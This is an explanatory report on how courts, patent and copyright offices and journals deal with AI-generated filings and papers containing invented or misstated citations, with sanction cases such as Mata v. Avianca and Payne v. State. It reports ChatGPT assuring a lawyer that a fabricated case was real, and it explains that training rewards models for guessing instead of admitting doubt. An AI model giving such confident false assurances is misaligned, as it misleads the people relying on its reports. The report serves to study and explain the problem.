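# How courts, patent offices and journals have handled AI-generated submissions after accepting them

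## What it means to accept a submission, and how acceptance can be undone

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that write text by predicting what comes next. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have used them to draft court filings, patent papers and scientific articles. They have also used image generators to make pictures that they then tried to copyright. Courts, government offices and publishers have put much of this material on the record and later found that some of it was false or did not qualify. A common fault is the invented citation, often called a hallucinated citation, which refers to a court case, paper or other source that does not exist. A misstated citation refers to a real source but misquotes it or attributes to it something it does not contain.

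Acceptance puts a submission on the official record. Courts accept documents by filing them, patent offices by granting patents, copyright offices by registering works, and journals by publishing papers. The amount of checking beforehand varies widely and largely determines which errors get through.

### What each institution checks beforehand

US federal courts accept filings almost automatically. Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure bars a clerk from refusing a paper solely because its form is wrong. Lawyers file electronically, and in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, for instance, a lawyer's document counts as filed on the day it enters the system, without anyone having to read it first.

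When a court accepts a filing, it relies on the signature instead of reading the document first. Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every filing, and litigants without a lawyer must sign their own. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, the signer promises that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal points are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what signing means. If the signer has not looked up the cited cases, the opposing lawyer, the judge's clerks and the judge have to do it.

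Patent examiners read applications before accepting them. They compare the claimed invention with earlier work and can refuse it. They check much less closely whether the person named as the inventor made the invention. According to *Improper Naming of Inventors*, a section of the United States Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, the office generally presumes that the named person is the real inventor. An examiner should reject an application for naming the wrong inventor only in the "rare situation" where the error is clear and the applicant has not asked to fix it.

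The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) keeps that presumption for work done with AI, and directs examiners to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. An applicant who lets an AI do the inventing but names a person as the inventor will normally pass this check.

The U.S. Copyright Office checks whether a work contains the sort of material copyright covers, but relies on the applicant for facts such as who made it. Its manual directs staff to register a claim if the application is acceptable on its face and nothing in it or the deposited copy contradicts the facts stated. According to legislative notes to the Copyright Act, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, copyright claims, unlike patent claims, are not examined for basic validity before a certificate is issued. Once the certificate is issued, a judge still presumes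 the copyright valid until the defendant effectively challenges it, so the defendant may first have to challenge a false statement about authorship.

Expert review at journals and academic conferences is a weak check on citations. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 reviewers from computer science and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewees looked up a few references, mostly those supporting the paper's main claim, and skipped the background ones. They said they lacked time and knowledge outside their own specialty, and felt that accuracy is the author's job. The number of citations to check has also grown. The average paper at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, cited about 15 works in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

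Reviewers also get little instruction on checking citations. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences and found that none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Only ICLR, a machine-learning conference, encouraged reviewers to look up cited work, and it did not specify how much.

Other evidence supports this, though it is mostly thin and mostly from computer science. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers admitted to not checking references thoroughly, but only 30 reviewers responded. *RefVerifier* (2026), which presents a tool for checking references, blames deadlines and workload. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) blames institutions, since peer review has never included a systematic check of citations.

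### What each can do afterwards

Because so little is checked before acceptance, it matters a lot who can reopen a decision afterwards. In the table below, a sanction is a penalty that a court or office imposes on someone who broke its rules. Cancellation removes all or part of a registration from the register. A retraction is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper.

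| Institution | What can happen after acceptance | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The judge strikes the filing, or fines or otherwise sanctions the filer | The opposing party, by motion; the judge, by an order to show cause |
| Court | The court suspends a lawyer from practice | The judge, or a disciplinary body acting on a complaint |
| Court | The court vacates (withdraws) a ruling | A party, by motion or appeal; the judge who issued it |
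| Patent office or court | A certificate corrects the named inventor | All the parties and owners together, at the office; a person left off the patent, by suing |
| Patent office | The office re-examines a patent in the light of new or corrected information | The patent's owner, among others |
| Court | A judge holds the patent invalid | Usually a party accused of infringing it |
| Copyright office | The office cancels the registration, or cancels it and issues a narrower one | The office itself, often after a tip or a news report |
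| Copyright office | A supplementary registration corrects or narrows the original | The copyright claimant |
| Journal or conference | The publisher corrects the paper | Usually the authors or editors |
| Journal or conference | The publisher retracts the paper | The authors, editors or publisher, often after a reader's complaint |

A court can consider sanctions for invented citations after an opponent's motion or by issuing an order to show cause, in which the judge tells someone to explain why they should not be penalised. Florida Justice's *FRCP 11 Sanctions*, a plain-English guide, explains that an opponent must first serve the motion on the filer and then wait 21 days before giving it to the court. The filer can escape the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper in that time. An order to show cause has no such grace period.

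U.S. patent law treats naming the wrong inventor as a correctable mistake. *Certificate of correction of applicant's mistake*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the patent office fix clerical errors made in good faith. The next section, 256, lets the office or a court correct the named inventors, and the error does not invalidate the patent if it can be corrected. *Correction of Inventorship*, a treatise chapter, confirms that a person left off a patent may seek correction in a district court. In 2011, Congress dropped the requirement that the mistake be made without deceptive intent. But correction still requires a human inventor to name, so section 256 cannot save a patent if an AI did all the inventing.

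Owners can also ask the office for a supplemental examination of information that was wrong or missing the first time, and the office must respond within three months. If they do this before an opponent raises the matter in litigation, a court generally cannot refuse to enforce the patent because of that information.

### How a language model produces an invented citation

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts each next word well. The finished model stores numerical weights rather than the documents themselves, so a string that appeared thousands of times may survive almost word for word, while one that appeared twice leaves fragments. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list 100 computer-science papers without access to search. Fifteen references were entirely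 right, 68 matched a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the record nearly verbatim. The model needed the least repetition to get titles and first authors right, and far more for journal names and page numbers. It hardly ever learned the years.

When a user asks for a reference on a narrow subject, the model gets the format right because citations have a rigid structure. It then fills each slot with something probable for that subject, such as a surname that occurs in the field, a phrase that occurs in titles or a respected journal. In Niimi's example, GPT-4.1 answered a question about a marketing technique by citing a 2010 article with four authors, a title, a journal, a volume and pages. Some of the surnames came from one real study and the opening of the title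 from another. The journal was also real, but the article did not exist.

Leaving the slot blank would avoid the error, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain why that seldom happens. Their argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is telling true statements from false ones. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the valid statements on some subject and $\mathcal{E}$ the plausible but false ones. Label a statement valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and try this on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong labels, then the rate at which the model itself generates errors obeys

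$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that ordinary training keeps small. Take birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term almost vanishes. If training gave the model no means of separating a person's real birthday from the others, the labels are little better than coin flips, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ comes close to one half, and nearly every date the model produces will be wrong. A simpler result follows for facts of this patternless kind: the error rate should be at least the share of them that occur just once in the training text.

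This seems to fit legal citations closely, though the paper does not apply it to them. A typical citation gives the volume and page of the reporter (the printed series) in which a decision appears, and neither number can be worked out from the case's name.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often teaches a model to guess when it should express doubt, because the model is tuned to score well on tests, and most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". They asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

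Newer models invent fewer citations than the first ones did, but progress has been uneven. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting requests and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of the citations wrong, meaning that the case did not exist or the name did not match the number. The error rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1.

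### Why search reduces the problem without ending it

Connecting the model to a search engine reduces citation errors but doesn't eliminate them, partly because the model may still fill in details from its weights. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three search-enabled models for full references to 931 real papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy fell by 27.7 percentage points from famous papers to recent ones, a gap that should have been small if the models had relied only on search. Many of the errors were minor, such as a wrong page number, so the share of references with errors overstates the number of invented works. When the models revised their references against publishers' records in a separate step, 78.3% were fully correct.

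Web addresses show the same weakness. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten AI systems with web search cited as sources. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. This suggests that the pages never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones. Agents that run long, many-step searches had a higher rate as a group than models that searched once (10.7% against 4.8%), though one of the two agents did well. None of the dead links from four of the OpenAI models had an archived copy. Real search results sometimes include pages that have since gone offline, so this pattern suggests that the models made up the addresses. When given a tool that tested each link, three newer models cut their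 dead links to under 1%.

A model that uses search can also find a real source and misdescribe it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools, built to retrieve real documents before answering, erred in 17% to 33% of their answers. Newer releases have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact rates will have changed.

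### Five kinds of legal citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real court filings into five kinds.

1. Non-existent case. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and there is no such case.
2. Wrong case name. A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to a different decision, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
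3. Wrong page. The case is right and the page is not: a brief sends the judge to page 511 of a volume for a passage on page 514. (Lawyers call the exact page reference a pincite.)
4. Misquotation. A plaintiff put a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" in quotation marks and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO*, whose text does not contain it.
5. Misrepresented content. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must show, and the opinion does not address the point.

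A citation to a non-existent case is plainly invented. A citation with the wrong case name is close to invented, since the name and the number both exist but don't belong together. Wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented content are misstated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes a non-existent case or a wrong name, while finding the other three kinds of error requires the text of the opinion. Software catches the five kinds at very different rates.

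Misrepresented content probably does the most harm of the five. A judge who searches for a non-existent case finds nothing and grows suspicious, but one who finds *Blackwell v. Eskin* at the cited location may well read no further. Misrepresentation is also the hardest of the five to define precisely, because lawyers have always stretched precedents.

### False statements and AI origin

Anyone with the right record can confirm or rule out each of the five errors. Looking up the cited page in the reporter, for example, shows whether the case is there. Rao and Callison-Burch make the same point about scholarly references, for which publishers' databases hold a correct value in every field. Whether a citation is false does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

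No register records whether AI wrote a submission. Detection software uses a passage's style to estimate the probability that a machine wrote it, which leads to some wrong accusations. Unless the text contains an obvious trace, such as a chatbot's stock phrase, an institution mostly depends on the author to admit that AI wrote it.

In most settings, AI origin breaks no rule. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry however the lawyer drafted the brief. Xu and colleagues note that large publishers such as *Nature* and IEEE require authors to disclose AI use, so an author who hides it breaks the disclosure rule. In patent law, the USPTO classes AI with laboratory equipment and asks only whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that someone had a definite and complete idea of it in mind. AI origin matters most directly in copyright, because US law protects only what a human author created.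 Patent and copyright cases both depend on what a person contributed, usually in private, and the office has little evidence of that beyond the person's word.

When a citation is invented, the two questions nearly become one, because people rarely make up cases and language models often do. An invented citation is strong evidence of AI use, but not proof. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009, and their software found more than ten human errors in briefs from 2012 to 2021. An empty search does not prove that a case is invented either, because free databases have gaps. In their test, 132 genuine citations returned no result on CourtListener, the main free collection of US court opinions.

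As a result, the known cases give a skewed picture of the scale of the problem. The UNC Law Library observes that the public sees only the instances in which someone was caught and a court reported it. A citation to a nonexistent case is far more likely to be caught than a subtle misreading, and both are more likely to be caught than a patent whose named inventor only typed the request.

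## Mata v. Avianca and the penalties courts have imposed since

The first high-profile case of AI-invented citations in US federal courts was a personal-injury suit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal decisions, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine".

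In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed the events from the lawyers' testimony and Schwartz's saved prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it replied in general terms without naming a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT produced them. He quoted from its summaries and excerpts without ever having the full text of any decision. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

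Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed the decisions were unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified later. Neither man withdrew the brief.

Castel looked for the cases himself and could not find several. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions, warning that he would otherwise dismiss the suit. LoDuca got a week's extension by lying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written.

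The invented opinions looked right at a glance, with docket numbers and the names of real judges. Castel called the legal analysis in one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The opinion opens as a claim over one man's death, turns into a complaint by another man whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it was not real. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

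On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, and on 25 May Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he had asked whether *Varghese* was real and the chatbot had answered that it was. He first offered these as proof that ChatGPT had misled him, but two weeks later he said the answers had confirmed his growing suspicions. At the hearing he admitted that he had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and not disclosed this.

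In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake ruling. He did not order an apology, reasoning that a compelled apology is not sincere.

The fine was small because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the lawyer or others from doing the same thing. Castel took into account the bad publicity, the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the training their firm had arranged. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees.

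Castel had raised the matter himself, so the lawyers had no 21-day grace period, and precedent in his circuit required him to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it partly because LoDuca had signed without checking anything, but largely because of what both men did after the warnings. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

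### How penalties have grown

Courts have since gone far beyond $5,000, though the rise has been uneven.

| Date | Court and case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | New York federal court, *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 fine; letters to the client and the judges named |
| February 2026 | Fifth Circuit, *Fletcher v. Experian* | $2,500 fine |
| March 2026 | Sixth Circuit, *Whiting v. City of Athens* | $15,000 fine for each of two lawyers; opponents' legal fees and double costs in three appeals |
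| April 2026 | Alabama Supreme Court, *Ibach v. Stewart* | Appeal dismissed; $17,200 to the opponent; double court costs; referral to the state bar |
| October 2026 | New York federal court | Nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use, after sanctions that ended the case |
| November 2026 | Ohio Supreme Court, Arleesha Wilson | Indefinite suspension, after a $7,500 federal penalty that she never paid |

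By mid-2025 some judges no longer thought small fines were enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, Judge Manasco wrote that inventing legal authority calls for "substantially greater accountability than the reprimands and modest fines" that had become common. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge sanctions Alabama lawyers over fake AI citations in filing* (2025), she added that such penalties have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer, as the state's Department of Corrections had done.

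Other judges have penalized lawyers by making them disclose the rulings against them. A bankruptcy judge ordered a former lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees to give the ruling against her to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in her active cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. In ABA Journal's *Sanctions ramping up in cases involving AI hallucinations*, John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, describes "real frustration" among judges.

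In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Heather Hersh appealed against sanctions imposed on a colleague at her firm. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, set the sanctions aside, but Hersh's reply brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod observed in *Fletcher* that false quotations from real cases have become a common form of the problem.

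Hersh told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She mentioned AI only when they asked about it directly, and then said it had only helped her organise arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court did not believe her. Another federal judge had sanctioned her eight months earlier for reckless conduct, without a fine. Even so, she paid half of what the *Mata* lawyers had paid, and Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

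The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, was much harsher a month later. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) arose from a string of lawsuits over a city fireworks show. Judge John Bush found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, not counting typing errors, in the briefs of two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. The court ordered them to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They answered none of these questions and replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it.

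Bush set the fines at $15,000 each because the misconduct spanned three appeals and smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". He also held it against both lawyers that they had been in trouble for dishonesty before, had defied the court's order, and were misbehaving in appeals against earlier sanctions.

The rule on frivolous appeals allows a court to award only fees and costs. Bush based the fines on the court's inherent authority, every court's power to protect its own proceedings, which a court can use only when it finds bad faith or something close to it. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026), a law firm's note, puts the total above $100,000. The two fines make up $30,000 of that, so most of the total is for the opponents' legal work.

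The lawyer's clients suffered too in *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026). W. Perry Hall wrote the appeal for two grandchildren who had sued their uncle over family trusts and lost. Justice McCool quotes page after page in which the uncle's lawyers listed Hall's citations to cases that did not exist and his quotations that were in no opinion. Hall responded in a footnote to his reply brief. He apologised for misquoting two articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool and promised that "The mistake will not recur." The citations in the next sentence included two more cases that do not exist. Justice Cook wrote separately that this was hard to explain unless Hall had used AI to write the apology.

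Hall later admitted everything, reported himself to the state bar and paid the $17,200 that his opponents estimated they had spent on the false citations. The court still dismissed the appeal and refused to let another lawyer file new briefs. It also required a second lawyer to sign anything Hall files there.

Justice Sellers objected to the dismissal. He argued that a lawyer is the client's agent and that the grandchildren had surely never authorised fake cases. He would have decided the appeal on its merits, though he thought the grandchildren would have lost anyway. Cook voted for dismissal because of the footnote, but wrote that courts should generally punish the lawyer and treat dismissal as one of the last resorts. The Sixth Circuit had not penalised Whiting because it had no evidence that he took part.

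The New York case of October 2026 went further. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge first imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a lawsuit as a punishment, usually by throwing out the offending side's claim or defence. He then ordered the lawyer to pay the people who had exposed him. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

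Ohio's suspension of Arleesha Wilson on 24 November 2026 is the heaviest professional penalty in the table, but fake citations were only part of the reason. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a federal suit in which the city of Cleveland pointed out that four cases she had cited did not exist. When the judge told her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of other case law. At a hearing, she first offered three cases with similar names or different dates, then admitted that she had used AI. She agreed to pay a $7,500 penalty at $250 a month but had paid nothing by the time of her disciplinary hearing. The complaint against her covered five client matters, and a couple had won $625,000 from her for malpractice after she mishandled their roofing dispute.

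Courts also continue to impose small penalties. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware ordered $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over legal authorities invented by AI but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Courts have also begun to punish invented facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who included police testimony made up by ChatGPT in a client's appeal of a murder conviction, The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

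Across these cases, the penalty seems to depend more on how the lawyer behaved after being caught than on the number of false citations. *Ibach* is a partial exception, since Hall cooperated fully at the hearing, but he had already repeated the offence in his apology. The largest payments are mostly reimbursements, and they grow with the work the other side had to do.

### Warnings for people without a lawyer

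Rule 11 also applies to self-represented litigants, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", and judges expect less research from someone with no legal training. Courts often stop at a warning. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals found invented cases in a self-represented man's brief, declined to penalise him, and warned that it might penalise future litigants who did the same. In 2023, an Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man whose authorities were fictitious but imposed no penalty, according to Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

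Courts are not always this lenient with people who represent themselves. Charlotin lists a Maine case from June 2023, a week before the *Mata* ruling, in which the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's fees. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a plaintiff suing Amazon without a lawyer had to pay what the company spent responding to his fabricated citations. A judge can make a self-represented litigant pay or can end the case, but there is no licence to suspend or professional body to notify.

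### Who finds the false citations

In *Mata*, *Whiting*, *Ibach* and the Cleveland case, the opposing side noticed the problem first. Justice Mendheim, writing separately in *Ibach*, called the opponent's lawyer the "first gatekeeper" against this kind of misconduct. He thought it had harmed the uncle and his lawyers more than it had harmed the court, since they had to research and answer unsupported arguments.

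Opponents are well placed to catch false citations because they have a reason to look up every case used against them. In an appeal, though, the side that appealed usually files the last brief, the reply, and the other side has no routine chance to answer it. Hersh's false quotations and Hall's second batch of fake cases were both in reply briefs. McCool's court had to check Hall's reply on its own, and his opinion records what actually appears at nearly every citation, including an Iowa child-endangerment case and an Ohio public-records dispute.

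Judges and their staff are also sometimes the first to find false citations. The Delaware court found the invented authorities itself. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit itself found seven citations made up by ChatGPT in a brief. In *Whiting*, a single footnote in the city's brief raised suspicion, and the judges then had to verify every citation in three appeals to decide on a sanction. Some false citations get past both the opponent and the court, and have ended up in judges' rulings.

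### Punishing a false citation without proving AI use

A court does not have to establish where a false citation came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked properly. She could not explain how they got into the brief, and denied using generative AI to write that part of it. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It made no finding on AI, because lawyers must verify citations whether or not software supplied them.

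Some courts have sanctioned lawyers without establishing that they used AI. The Sixth Circuit sanctioned Irion and Egli for fake citations in *Whiting*, but the judges never expressly found that the two had used AI, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). In December 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi ordered a lawyer to pay more than $20,000 and take a course on AI errors, although the judge only strongly suspected AI use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025).

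AI use does matter when a lawyer lies about it. Hersh was fined partly for her evasions. In May 2026 a federal judge in Alabama removed a lawyer from a case and barred him from practising in the district after finding that he had misused AI and then destroyed the evidence (Law360, *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions*, 2026).

Courts can leave open whether a lawyer used AI, so anyone who counts AI cases has to guess at some of them. According to Newsroom America, a commercial tracker of AI failures listed generative AI as the system involved in *State v. Smith*, even though it also reported the lawyer's denial. The denial does not prove that she avoided AI.

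### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited count, which covers decisions from around the world. It stood at 1,398 in early May 2026 and 1,455 on 17 May. By mid-November it had passed 2,000, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), published by the non-profit Free Law Project. That is about three new decisions a day since May. Most of the decisions counted involve self-represented litigants, and more than 800 involve lawyers.

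The database covers only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Charlotin says including the unconfirmed ones is a judgment call. He leaves out accusations that no court took up and false citations with no sign of AI. The count also misses fake cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them.

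Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to find out which lawyers get caught. She read the orders in 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the firms. About half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, and in 18 of those it was a version of ChatGPT. Six involved paid specialist tools from the legal publisher Westlaw.

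These figures cover only lawyers who were caught, and the study has no comparison group. Small practices may use AI more carelessly or have nobody to check a draft, but they also make up a large share of the profession. Large firms may make similar mistakes and catch more of them before filing. Pfefferkorn attributes the pattern to a lack of time and support in small offices, and to legal AI products that have promised these lawyers more accuracy than they deliver.

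She excluded another 160 US cases because the litigants represented themselves. These already outnumbered the lawyers' cases, and she doubts that professional training will reduce their number.

### Do penalties deter?

Castel set his fine to deter other lawyers as well as the two before him. Nearly three years later, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", citing Charlotin's count of 239 US cases involving lawyers. Pfefferkorn's sample four months earlier had contained 114 cases. Bush also took the "continuous stream" of new cases as evidence that small fines had failed.

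The rising count does not prove this. The number of decisions in a year is roughly

$$D = N \times p \times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $p$ is the share of those with an invented citation, and $c$ is the share of the bad ones that a court catches and writes about. Penalties are meant to reduce $p$. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 2% contain an invented citation. If courts write about a quarter of the 200 bad briefs, there are 50 decisions. Now suppose that fear of fines halves the error rate to 1% while the number of AI-assisted briefs rises to 40,000. The count doubles to 100, even though lawyers have become twice as careful. These numbers are made up, because nobody knows the real ones.

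The limited evidence suggests that $N$ and $c$ have both risen. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges now know what to look for, and Charlotin invites readers to send him cases, so he probably misses fewer than he did in 2023. A falling count would also be hard to interpret, since $p$ depends on the model as well. Newer versions of ChatGPT invent fewer cases than those of 2023, so the count could fall even if the fines had no effect on lawyers.

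Repeat offences are a more direct test of whether a penalty changes the behaviour of the lawyer who receives it. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that a lawyer relied on AI in a malpractice suit and again on appeal. But five is a small share of the lawyers in 114 cases, and some of the repeat filings may date from before the first penalty. Most lawyers who have been fined have not turned up again. This is consistent with deterrence, but also with the simpler explanation that being caught in public taught them how the software fails.

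Fines also cannot deter lawyers who do not know that AI can invent cases. Schwartz had never heard that ChatGPT could do so. That excuse had become less credible by 2026, and Elrod rejected it outright, but Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of new cases followed the American Bar Association's formal warning of July 2024. She suggests that some lawyers will not take notice until every court makes them declare that they understand the risk, though she expects some would sign the declaration and file fake cases anyway. Several courts have tried such rules.

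Penalties probably deter self-represented litigants the least. Many have only one case in their lives, so they have no later filings for a penalty to improve, and few are likely to read about sanctions on other people.

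## Court decisions that relied on cases that do not exist

A false citation does more harm once a judge adopts it, because the ruling binds people until a court overturns it. This happened in the Georgia murder case of Hannah Payne, who was sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring, falsely imprisoning him and possessing a firearm during the crime. Payne asked for a new trial, and Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request.

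According to Justice Benjamin Land's 2026 opinion for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, Leslie used AI software to write her briefs and did not check the cases it gave her. She used it again for a proposed order, a draft ruling that one side's lawyer prepares for the judge to sign. Proposed orders are common in American trial courts because they save judges time. On 12 September 2025 the trial judge denied Payne a new trial in an order that was mostly Leslie's work. At least eleven of its citations were to cases that do not exist or do not support the point.

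The justices raised the problem themselves when they heard Payne's appeal in March 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. They asked Leslie whether the citations had been in her draft. She said she did not believe so, and that the order "was revised". The justices pointed out that her own briefs cited the same cases. Two days later they ordered her to explain in writing. Within a week she swore that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order and had verified nothing. She listed twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

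On 5 May 2026 the court vacated the order and sent the case back. The trial judge has to write a new order without false citations, and neither side's lawyers may draft it. Payne's conviction stands in the meantime. The court barred Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the use of AI. The district attorney, Tasha Mosley, told the court that she had already suspended Leslie and reported her to the state bar, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). The court also admonished Mosley's office, though two justices dissented on that point. One of them, Justice LaGrua, argued that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff.

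Land said less about the judge who signed the order. He urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, since AI may have written them. In a footnote, he left any discipline to the state bar and the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which handles complaints against Georgia judges.

Ten weeks before the order in Payne's case, Georgia's Court of Appeals had vacated a divorce ruling for the same reason. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after notifying her only by publication. She had moved to Texas, and later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that cited two non-existent cases.

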